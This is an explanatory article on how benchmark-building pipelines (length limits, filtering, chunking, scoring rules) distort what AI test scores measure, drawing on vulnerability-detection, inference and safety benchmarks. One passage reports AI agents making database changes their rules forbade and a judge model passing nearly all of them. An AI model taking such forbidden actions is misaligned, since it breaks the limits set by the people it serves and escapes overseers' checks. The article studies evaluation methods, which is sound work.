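# How the tools used to build AI benchmarks leave hidden artifacts in the test data

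## How a benchmark is built and what a construction artifact is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, and governments have started to rely on them too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to be central to identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

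Every benchmark has a *construct*, the ability or tendency that its builders want to measure. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. This breakdown comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. No test can include every possible word problem, so the builders pick some, and readers treat the score as an estimate for the rest. The full set of cases the score should apply to is the *target population*.

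Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling, even as part of their method, while 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. One of their examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that work out neatly by hand, and an AI benchmark that reuses the problems inherits this restriction without anyone intending it. A model's score on old AIME problems is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles arithmetic with large, awkward numbers.

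Software can impose restrictions in much the same way, and those are harder to spot.

### From raw material to a test file

A team might want to measure how reliably a language model declines to help with fraud in real conversations. These range from a blunt one-line request to a forty-message exchange in which the fraudulent purpose emerges slowly.

The team starts by collecting chat logs, forum posts and older safety benchmarks. It can't access private conversations, and a platform may already have deleted the worst ones. A similar problem is well documented in finance. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes benchmarks that focus on currently listed companies and rarely include bankrupt firms.

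Next the team cuts the material into items. Language models read text in *tokens*, units that are often part of a word, and each model accepts only so many at once. If a conversation exceeds the limit, the team can drop it, keep only the beginning (*truncation*), or divide it into *chunks* that each become a separate item. The safety dataset behind *Chain of Risk* (2026) excludes "excessively long" prompts because their length would make it unreliable to generate responses or have a judge model score them. This precaution is sensible, but it means the dataset contains no evidence about such prompts.

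Next, contractors or models label each item "should refuse" or "should help", and the team pays people to write extra items where the logs contain too few examples. Attention and money are limited, and someone who earns a few cents per sentence will find a formula and reuse it. The finished labels make up the *answer key*, the answers that the benchmark counts as correct.

Raw collections contain many repeats, so the team removes *near-duplicates*, items whose similarity to another item exceeds a chosen threshold. The size of the collection limits how the team can do this. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyFlow*, built a safety benchmark automatically in four days from two million harmful texts. Clustering that many texts required too much computation, so they deleted any text whose similarity to another was above 0.75. They skipped a further check for similar sentence structure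 because it would have taken too long.

The next step is filtering. Zhu and colleagues tested every prompt on a random set of models and discarded the prompts that failed to draw a harmful reply. This is a *difficulty filter*, which keeps only the items that chosen models answer wrongly. The choice of models depends on what the team can afford to run. Without the filter, the pipeline kept 69,436 prompts, and the gap between the safest and least safe models was about 13 percentage points. On the finished set of 23,446 prompts, the gap was about 33 points.

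During validation, someone checks the answer key. Expert time is scarce, so teams look for ways to flag suspicious items automatically. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged questions where most models' answers differed from the key. An automated verifier then checked 998 of the flagged questions against outside sources, confirming 238 as label errors and finding 653 to be false alarms. Deleting every flagged question would therefore have removed far more sound questions than bad ones.

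Finally, the team packages the surviving items with the answer key and a script that queries models and scores their replies. The script sets its own limits, such as how many tokens a model may write and what form an answer must take.

Many of the limits in this process are *tooling constraints*, practical limits of the software or models that the builders use. They are not mistakes in themselves, since a team with no length limit and no similarity threshold would never finish.

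### Four kinds of artifact

A *construction artifact* is a regularity in test data that comes from how the builders made the data and that changes what a score measures. If a clean-up script puts a full stop at the end of every prompt but models behave the same with or without it, the score still measures the same thing, so the full stop is not a construction artifact.

*Selection* artifacts come from which items the builders keep. If the fraud team drops every conversation over the length limit, the benchmark measures refusal only in short conversations, even if its title suggests a wider scope.

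*Damage* occurs when an item stays in the benchmark but loses some of its content during construction. Suppose truncation cuts a conversation just before the message in which the user reveals a harmful plan. The remaining text is a harmless question about invoices, but it is still labeled "should refuse", so a model that answers it helpfully loses a point.

*Leakage* means that items contain cues that reveal the label. Suppose the team took its harmful prompts from forums and its harmless ones from a textbook. Slang then predicts "should refuse", and a model can score well by relying on it, without having the ability under test. Such a cue is called a *shortcut*. Eriksson and colleagues cite the case of an image classifier that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays because it recognised chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images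 with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%.

*Scoring* artifacts come from rules that reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a benchmark that limited output to five tokens, through a service that required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, but the model still scored 0.3% because some of the error messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. They also found that another model scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the start had to match.

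One constraint can produce several kinds of artifact at once. A length limit causes selection if the team drops long conversations and damage if it truncates them. If fraudulent conversations also tend to be longer than innocent ones, truncation causes leakage too, because a text that breaks off mid-sentence is probably fraudulent.

### What does not count

*Contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, also inflates scores, but the same file can be contaminated for one model and clean for another. Eriksson and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 on programming puzzles from the site Codeforces, in which it regularly solved easy puzzles posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. There was nothing wrong with how the puzzles were written. Trying to remove contamination can, however, bias the selection of test items. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026)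 points out that deleting suspected contaminated items leaves a subset that may not represent the original benchmark.

Random label errors, which are spread evenly across types of item, lower the best achievable score and make it harder to tell models apart. Label errors become a scoring artifact when they are concentrated in one type of item, such as long conversations that tired labellers skimmed.

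A declared narrowing of scope isn't an artifact either, though the two can be hard to tell apart. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) draws on four older benchmarks and aims to keep only prompts that ask a model to write malicious code, not those that ask for explanations. It reports the counts for each source at each stage, which is rare and useful. CySecBench shrank from 12,662 prompts to 632, while all 473 prompts from RMCBench remained. Most of that difference is intended, since CySecBench consists largely of knowledge questions.

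The first cut reduced CySecBench from 12,662 prompts to 1,820 before any judge model assessed them. Young and Moody describe this cut in one place as a search for command verbs such as "write" or "develop", but in another as a merging of paraphrases. A verb search would have removed any request for malware that avoided the listed verbs, and no statement of scope covers that exclusion.

### The arithmetic of selection

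Selection has a simple formula. Give every case in the target population a *retention probability* r, the chance that it survives every step of the pipeline, and let c be a model's chance of success on it. The population score is the average of c, written E[c]. Cases enter the benchmark in proportion to r, so the expected benchmark score is E[rc] / E[r]. The covariance of two quantities, Cov(r, c), measures how far they rise and fall together, and it equals E[rc] − E[r]E[c]. Substituting gives:

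benchmark score − population score = Cov(r, c) / E[r]

Survey statisticians have used this result for decades to study people who don't answer questionnaires. In their version, a person's propensity to respond replaces r. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit this version to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem.

In the fraud benchmark example, half of real conversations are short, with a retention probability of 0.9, and the model handles 90% of them correctly. The other half are long, with a retention probability of 0.3, and the model handles 50% of them correctly. Its true success rate is therefore 70%. If 1,000 conversations go through the pipeline, it keeps 450 of the 500 short ones and 150 of the 500 long ones. The model succeeds on 405 of the short conversations kept and 75 of the long ones, so it scores 480 out of 600, or 80%. The formula gives the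 same 10-point difference, since the covariance of 0.06 divided by the average retention of 0.6 is 0.10.

A uniform ten-point bonus would do little harm to comparisons between models, but the bonus isn't uniform, because c differs from model to model. Take a second model that is slightly worse on short conversations and much better on long ones:

| | Share of real cases | Retention probability | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
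|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 50% | 0.9 | 90% | 80% |
| Long conversations | 50% | 0.3 | 50% | 70% |
| True rate | | | 70% | 75% |
| Benchmark score | | | 80% | 77.5% |

Model B is the safer model, and the benchmark ranks it second.

The formula also explains why heavy discarding is sometimes harmless, since the bias depends on whether survival is correlated with success. Flygare and Hedlin surveyed a university department in Stockholm where only 23 of 82 people replied, yet the salaries of those who replied and those who didn't were almost identical. Their mail survey of the town of Solna had a higher response rate, 41%, but was much more biased, with respondents earning about 383,000 kronor on average, compared with 352,000 for the whole sample.

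Adding items to a benchmark reduces sampling error, the chance variation from which items happened to be included, but it does not remove the bias. Model A's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 600 items and under 0.2 with 60,000. In both cases the score settles around 80%, while the true value is 70%. A simulation in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows the same effect with evaluation data. It selected responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then treated the result as a random sample. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

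The value of r is rarely known for real pipelines, but occasionally a paper reports enough to do part of the calculation. *STaD* (2026), which presents a method for finding gaps in models' skills, filtered a set of hard mathematics problems from 1,324 down to 773. The accuracy of one small model, Granite 3.3 8B, rose from 36.6% to 46.4%. By subtraction, it had solved only 126 of the 551 discarded problems, or 23%. *STaD* attributes the rise to the removal of ambiguous or noisy problems. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the filter had removed problems that were clear but harder. The mix of topics stayed similar, but problems on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty, so someone would have to read the discarded problems to tell which explanation is correct.

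People outside the team usually can't tell what was filtered out, because the released file contains only the items that were kept. Anyone who downloads the fraud benchmark will find 450 short conversations and 150 long ones, and nothing in the file indicates that the real ratio is one to one. The documentation often doesn't help. Eriksson and colleagues report that it is frequently hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was made. Working from documentation alone, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of the 72 pipeline settings they examined.

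### The founding case: inference without the premise

Leakage is easier for outsiders to detect, because the cue has to be in the released items. The problem became famous through a case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether, given a premise, a second sentence called the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction).

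Stanford researchers collected examples in bulk for the SNLI dataset by showing crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each type. This produced about 550,000 labelled pairs. A successor, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. In principle, the correct label can't be inferred without the premise. The classifier still got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with about 35% for guessing the same way.

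The workers' writing habits left patterns throughout the data. To contradict a caption, many used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people in it were sleeping. To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made neutral sentences longer. To write something certainly true, they made the caption vaguer, such as by changing a dog to an animal. Some of this probably comes from the instructions. The worked example for SNLI had two dogs running through a field, and its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

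Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those that the premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and retested three leading inference systems. The best system scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The large drop on the hard part suggests that the systems relied on the cues, but the hard score is still well above guessing, so they did not rely on the cues alone.

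In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier that gets only part of each item. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The gap was widest where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. On SNLI, for example, the classifier scored 69.0%, against 34.3% for guessing the most common label. On three of the five datasets where people only judged existing pairs, it did no better than that guess.

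Automatic construction can also leave artifacts. In one dataset, FN+, software made many of the false hypotheses by swapping a word in a sentence, which often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that their classifier had correctly labeled entailed and 50 that it had correctly labeled not entailed. Of the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others. The classifier had apparently learned to treat bad grammar as a sign that a hypothesis was not entailed.

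Another dataset in the study, SPR, is harder to judge. The premise-blind classifier scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published system that used both sentences. Many of its hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label without a premise because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues put this in a separate category from giveaway words. A model that uses such knowledge is in a sense understanding language, but it isn't doing the inference the dataset was meant to test.

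Deleting the easy items can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it would become a cue against contradiction. The individual items were correct, as when a sentence about a dog entails one about an animal. The problem was how often such generalizations went with the entailment label.

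## Context-length limits and what they cut off

When an item is too long for a model, the people building or running a benchmark can truncate it, exclude it, or replace it with something shorter, such as a summary or retrieved passages. As in the fraud example, truncation causes damage and exclusion causes selection. Replacement is harder to classify because a person or program has to decide which parts matter, and that decision can drop the evidence or give away the answer.

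The best-documented examples come from vulnerability detection, in which a model reads one function and decides whether it contains a security flaw. The flaw can be a single line in a long function, and many models trained for this task read only about the first 512 tokens.

### How much code lies beyond the limit

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the functions labeled vulnerable in three widely used datasets exceeded each of three common context-length limits. They measured length in tokens, using the tokenizer of CodeT5, a code model.

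| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

The averages in the paper's text and table differ (49.3% and 52.8% for the 512-token limit), so the figures for each dataset are safer to use.

One of their examples is CVE-2014-2669, a flaw in a PostgreSQL function that calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of entries by the size of each. On a 32-bit system the result can overflow, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. The multiplication is on line 73, which starts at token 692. If a model is limited to the first 512 tokens, its input contains the declarations and some routine checks but not the multiplication, even though the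 correct answer is still "vulnerable".

Evertz and colleagues also reviewed all 72 papers they found on language models and security at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that truncation was present in 14 papers, partly present in 4 and likely present in 6, for a total of 24, or a third. Elsewhere the paper reports 28%, which would match the total without the four partial cases. Reviewers' agreement on this question was only fair (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the total is approximate. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer.

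The dataset percentages count functions subject to truncation but don't measure lost accuracy, because a 3,000-token function may have its flaw on the third line, which truncation would leave in place. Evertz and colleagues call the percentages a lower bound, since a flaw can also depend on code outside the function, as it did for all 151 vulnerable functions examined in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024). However, the percentages are an upper bound on how many functions lose the decisive line in their own code.

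### From exposure to wrong labels

If a vulnerable function is 2,048 tokens long and the line that reveals the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in it, a 512-token limit keeps that line a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 such functions, 250 still contain the flaw after truncation, but all 1,000 are still labeled "vulnerable". A detector that judged the visible code perfectly would therefore flag 250 and score 25%, while one that simply flagged every text that filled its window would score 100%.

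The second strategy would work fairly well on real data too. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) divided PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of roughly equal size. In the shortest group, 0.27% of functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest. Ranking the test functions by length alone gave an AUC of 0.813, close to the 0.836 of CodeBERT, a trained model that reads the first 510 tokens. Truncation can therefore remove the flaw but leave a useful cue, because a text that fills the window probably came from a long function.

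In the same data, the assumption that flaws are spread evenly roughly holds for very long functions. Among vulnerable functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% had their fix entirely beyond the first 510 tokens, while an even spread would put at least 87% there. The difference may arise because flaws are slightly more common near the start, or because fixes often touch several places, which makes it more likely that one of them is early.

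In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared vulnerable functions in PrimeVul with their repaired versions. In 1,473 of 5,480 pairs (27%), truncation made the two versions identical, even though their labels were opposite. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same text must get one function in each of these identical pairs wrong, so its accuracy on the functions in all 5,480 pairs can't exceed 86.6%.

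Evidence is mixed on whether detectors improve when they can read the whole function. Bian and colleagues had CodeBERT read overlapping windows that covered the full code, then measured how often it rated the vulnerable version of a function as riskier than the repaired one. With this change alone, the share fell slightly, from 41.9% to 38.8%. Repairs usually make a function longer, and the model had learned to treat length as a sign of vulnerability. When they also trained it to rank the two versions correctly and controlled for length, full coverage seemed to help. For pairs whose fix lay beyond the first 510 tokens, the share was 63%, compared with 48% for a truncated variant. That variant also lacked two smaller training aids, so truncation may not explain the whole gap.

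### Excluding or replacing long items

Excluding long functions avoids these false labels. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) kept only functions of up to 1,024 tokens from three vulnerability datasets, because UniXcoder, one of the models compared, could not read longer ones. This gave every model the same data, which is a reasonable aim.

Length limits exclude many vulnerable functions because long functions contain most of the flaws. Bian and colleagues' figures imply that the longest fifth of PrimeVul's training functions, those with more than 660 tokens, holds about 62% of the vulnerable ones. A limit of 1,024 tokens removes fewer functions, but by Evertz and colleagues' count it would still exclude 43% of PrimeVul's vulnerable ones. A score on the remaining functions is weak evidence of how well a model handles long functions, which a security team has most reason to check.

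Builders can keep long functions in a benchmark by replacing them with shorter text, but a lot depends on how they choose that text. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) shortens any pair over 1,500 characters to the lines that the fix changed, plus up to eight lines of context. This keeps the relevant code in view, but it also means the model no longer has to find a suspicious passage in a long function. The pipeline finds it by using the fix, which the paper acknowledges is not available in real scanning.

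Li and colleagues extracted code with a method that doesn't require knowing the fix. Their program starts from lines with features that often matter for security, such as pointers, arrays and arithmetic, then follows their connections to the rest of the code and stops at 512 tokens. Models trained and tested on these extracts did 4% better on average than models trained and tested on the original functions. Some of that gain may come from an easier test, since the test items changed along with the training data.

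### Limits on the answer

Limits on output can distort scores just as badly, as with the five-token limit on SecEval. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and varied only the maximum answer length.

| Maximum answer length | Answers that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 tokens | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 tokens | 3.0% | 92.04% |
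| 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of answers finished, yet 51.55% were correct. Some truncated answers must therefore have reached the right number before the cut, so the share of truncated answers can't simply be added back to the score. Verma recommends reporting that share with every result, along with the limit, the actual answer lengths and the rules for when the model stops.

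A token limit that suits an ordinary model can be far too low for one that writes out its reasoning first. With reasoning switched on and a total limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used every token on reasoning before reaching an answer section, and scored 8.4%. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting a smaller model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its attempts hit the lower limit. The model held up best on MATH-500, where many problems have short solutions. A low limit therefore makes the score depend more on problems that need little working.

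Evaluators then have to decide what to do with unfinished answers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counted them as wrong in a test where GPT-5 added binary numbers at medium reasoning effort. Between 3% and 25% of its responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. This happened most often on problems of intermediate size, so for three of the four formats accuracy didn't fall steadily as the problems grew. Excluding the unfinished answers would have raised accuracy at some sizes by as much as 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it would also have brought back the selection problem, because the model probably ran out of tokens on the problems that were hardest for it.

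Another option is to change how the model runs. In *Same question, different history* (2026), the reasoning model GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases. Switching off its deliberation raised this to about 95%. This is a sensible fix for a study of what models say, but the results then describe the model without deliberation, which may not be how people use it.

Safety evaluations also require a choice of output length. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, found that the number of generated tokens could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30% when responses were scored by matching set phrases. It fixed the number at 512 to make results comparable.

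### Limits on what the grader reads

Even when a model finishes its answer, the grader may receive only part of it. *SafeStart* (2026) used two models to judge whether answers were harmful. One received the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, and the other, used for a second opinion, received the first 512. If an answer begins with harmless background and becomes dangerous at token 1,100, neither judge receives the dangerous part.

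In at least one study, shortening the text that a judge model read had little effect on its verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that handle simulated airline and retail customers and can change records in a database. The judge read up to 600 characters of each tool result and 12,000 characters of each transcript, with the middle removed from longer ones. Of 120 episodes that people had also labeled, 57 exceeded these limits. When Im gave the judge the full text, its agreement with the human labels changed by at most two percentage points. In 11 episodes, the agent had made a change that the rules forbade. The judge passed all 11 after reading the shortened transcripts and still passed 10 after reading the full text.

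A summary did more harm than truncation in this study, even though nearly half of the transcripts were too long. In some versions of the system, a second model checked a summary of the evidence before the agent changed a record. The summary left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. In the episodes that Im traced, the second model rejected valid requests because these details were missing.

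The choice of what to cut also affects which mistakes a grader can miss. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) drops the oldest steps of an agent's record until the rest fits into 8,192 tokens, so an early mistake can disappear while its consequences remain. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) compresses tool results and removes repetition, while trying to keep whatever is relevant to failure. This could work better, but only if the compression rules preserve the relevant evidence. *StopLoss* (2026) cuts from the middle and marks the gap, so a reader can see where evidence may be missing. It also gives every judge the same shortened text and rejects any input that is still too long.

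### Whether longer context windows solve the problem

Current models can easily read a function of several thousand tokens, so there is no longer a good reason to truncate functions at 512. Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul still contain functions longer than 512 tokens, and anyone can rerun those tests with a model that reads more. The old scores still reflect truncated input, so when a newer model scores higher, the gain may come partly from reading more of the long functions.

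If the builders saved only the shortened items or deleted the long ones, a longer window doesn't help, and someone would have to rebuild the dataset from the original source. New work can also carry over old limits when it makes comparisons with older models, as with the 1,024-token cutoff in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*. Some material is still too long. PrimeVul includes functions of more than 276,938 tokens, and Li and colleagues expect truncation to remain a problem for tasks that require understanding a whole code repository, the setting used by benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

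## Splitting material into chunks

A longer context window brings back text that a length limit cut off, but it doesn't help if the builders split the material into units that are too small. Suppose the fraud team splits its forty-message conversations into single messages and gives each message the whole conversation's label. One item is then a request for an invoice template for a roofing company, labeled "should refuse". The message is complete, but the fraud lay in the conversation as a whole, and honest customers often make the same request.

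Each chunk now carries a label that depends on the whole text it came from. This limits the score of any model, however capable. If the same request appears in 30 fraudulent conversations and 70 honest ones, a model that sees only the request can do no better than help every time, which is right in 70% of cases. Splitting does no harm when the label depends only on what is inside the chunk, such as whether a message contains a phone number.

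### Functions without their programs

Vulnerability detection is again the best-documented case. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme surveyed 81 papers on machine-learning detectors that leading software engineering and security venues published between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, and in 95% of those from 2024, the task was to judge single functions in isolation. Only ten papers worked with whole files, programs, repositories or commits (saved sets of changes to a program).

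One of their examples, CVE-2021-29599, involves a TensorFlow Lite function that divides a block of data into equal slices. The function takes the number of slices as an argument and divides by it without checking for zero, so the program crashes if a caller passes zero. The function might not need the check, because every caller might already rule out zero. Those callers are elsewhere in the program, so a model that sees only this function can't tell whether it is vulnerable.

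To find out how common this is, two of the researchers examined 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 each from the datasets BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They spent more than 150 hours reading the fixes and any published descriptions of the flaws. Only 151 of the functions actually contained the flaw, and they judged that a reader could not identify it from the function alone in any of them. In about nine out of ten cases, the flaw depended on the behavior of another function or on the arguments passed to the labeled function.

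Functions labeled secure had the same problem in reverse. Risse and colleagues took 90 of them, tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded with 82.

Splitting also explains many of the wrong labels. All three datasets are built from commits that fix a security flaw, and every function that such a commit changed is labeled vulnerable. But a commit that fixes a buffer overflow might add a size parameter to one function, update every function that calls it, and tidy up some spacing. By the paper's counts, 105 of the 146 wrong labels came from side changes like these, in functions that had never contained the flaw.

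The study uses a strict test, counting a function labeled secure as needing context if any reasonable caller could make it dangerous. That is true of a lot of code that uses a pointer without checking it. A detector could still do better than chance without being certain if, for example, unchecked divisions are exploitable more often than checked ones. So the study shows that even a perfect reader couldn't recover most of the labels with certainty from the functions alone, but it doesn't prove that the functions contain no useful evidence.

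Detectors nevertheless scored high on these datasets, so Risse and colleagues tested how well a classifier could do without understanding code. They gave it only the count of each word in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best detector compared, F1 | Word counts only, F1 | Flagging every function, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
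| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last column is the baseline for the others, and it follows from the share of functions labeled vulnerable in each dataset (4.5%, 47.9% and 5.4%). On BigVul, word counts do far better than flagging everything, so a function's vocabulary must predict its label. On Devign, even the best detector is only about three points above flagging everything, so F1 is a poor guide and accuracy is more informative. The word-count classifier got 63% right, compared with 68% for the best detector and about 52% for always answering "secure". On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless. Risse and colleagues showed that a classifier can score high on BigVul without using the code's structure, but they didn't show that published detectors rely on the same cues.

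### How much a score reflects the habit of flagging

A model that flags every function scores well on Devign because about half of the functions are labeled vulnerable. The same is true of paired tests, in which a model separately judges a vulnerable function and its repaired version. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran seven models on six sets of such pairs and scored the same answers in two ways. F1 treats each function as a separate item. The pair score gives credit only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.

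A model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p catches a share p of the vulnerable functions, and half of its flags are correct, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + 2p). Its pair score is p(1 − p). If it flags everything, its F1 rises to 0.67 but its pair score is zero.

Real models show a similar pattern. These are four of the results on a set of 1,000 pairs:

| Model | Flagged both versions | Pair correct | Pair reversed | F1 |
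|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same F1, but Grok 4.3 got more than twice as many pairs right. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder got about the same number of pairs right, but their F1 scores are 15 points apart because GPT-5.2 flagged far more. Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between F1 and the share of pairs where the model flagged both versions was 0.86. The rank correlation between F1 and the pair score was only 0.16, which is not clearly different from zero.

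The pair score has a weakness too. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models, including 61 open models they added later, and 65 of them scored below the 25% of pairs that a coin flip gets right. A coin flip also gets 25% of pairs backwards, so they subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives a coin flip an average score of zero. The scores of 37 models were indistinguishable from zero. But 64 of the 68 gave both versions the same answer more often than independent guesses would, so they weren't answering at random. Their verdicts seem to depend mostly on the code that the two versions share.

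Missing context may not be the only reason for these low scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. For pairs of similar length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The function text therefore contains information that the models' verdicts don't reflect.

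This doesn't contradict Risse and colleagues, because ranking two versions is much easier than judging one. Anyone who sees the TensorFlow function with and without a check for zero can tell which is safer, even without knowing how the rest of the program calls it. The classifier also seems to have learned to recognize the code that repairs add, since it was right only about 55% of the time when the repair had removed code instead.

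### Alternatives to a yes-or-no label

Risse and colleagues discuss several replacements for the function-level label. A detector could abstain when the function alone doesn't contain enough information to judge, but in their sample it would have had to abstain on every real flaw. Judging single lines probably wouldn't help, since a line has even less context. Judging whole files should help more, but it locates a flaw less precisely for the developer. A program could also collect the relevant code from several functions around a suspicious statement, but that statement would have to be found first.

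A benchmark could also keep asking models to judge individual functions but supply the whole repository as context. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul all record the commit that each function came from, so anyone can reconstruct the surrounding program. The added context would make many more of the questions answerable. A model could still pass by relying on vocabulary alone, so the benchmark would still need to check for that shortcut.

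Another option is to change what counts as an answer. For the TensorFlow function, a useful answer is that it crashes if a caller passes zero, which is true whether or not any caller does. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, a system that reports findings of this kind. It prompts a language model to list what a function does, infer what the developer assumed, and work out when each assumption would fail. One test function cancels a payment after checking its status and the site it belongs to. CREED reported that a user of that site could cancel someone else's payment.

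A second model scores these findings by comparing them with the public description of the known flaw and with its fix, and the researchers check every match. CREED found 39 of 50 recent flaws and produced 310 findings, or 7.9 for each known flaw it found. The same underlying model, using extended reasoning and a simpler prompt, found 34 and produced 11.3 findings for each. This ratio matters because a system could otherwise score well by listing every conceivable problem.

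Whoever reads a report of conditional findings still has to check the context. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each of the 50 functions, and 37 described real flaws, including 14 they hadn't been looking for. Ten of the 13 false alarms correctly described a danger that a caller or a called function already prevented.

Their test set is also selective. To be confident they had the right function, they kept a flaw only if its fix changed a single function or its public description pointed to one, so the result may not carry over to flaws spread across several functions.

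### Questions written from single passages

When a code benchmark labels individual functions, the correct label often depends on context that the model doesn't get. Text benchmarks can have the opposite problem, because a question meant to test the use of a whole document may need only one passage.

When a search system splits documents into passages and indexes each one separately, a passage can lose the context needed to find it. For example, one passage of a Danish law says that the state pays for the consulting service described in section 163. Only section 163 explains that this service is free advice for children with reduced physical or mental functioning and their families. Someone who asks whether the state pays for that advice needs the passage about costs, but that passage doesn't mention children.

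*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) examined three benchmarks (DAPR, ConTeb and SitEmb) that are meant to test whether search systems can use context from the rest of a document. All three rely heavily on questions from older datasets, most of which don't appear to have been designed for this purpose. ConTeb checks that the target passage alone isn't enough to answer the question. But the passage can also be insufficient because the question is vague or the answer is missing, so the check doesn't prove that the rest of the document would help.

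None of the three benchmarks removes questions that an ordinary search system can solve without context. Jalocha and Michelsen accept that many of the questions may need context, but object that nobody has shown how many do, except in small hand-checked or hand-written portions of DAPR and ConTeb.

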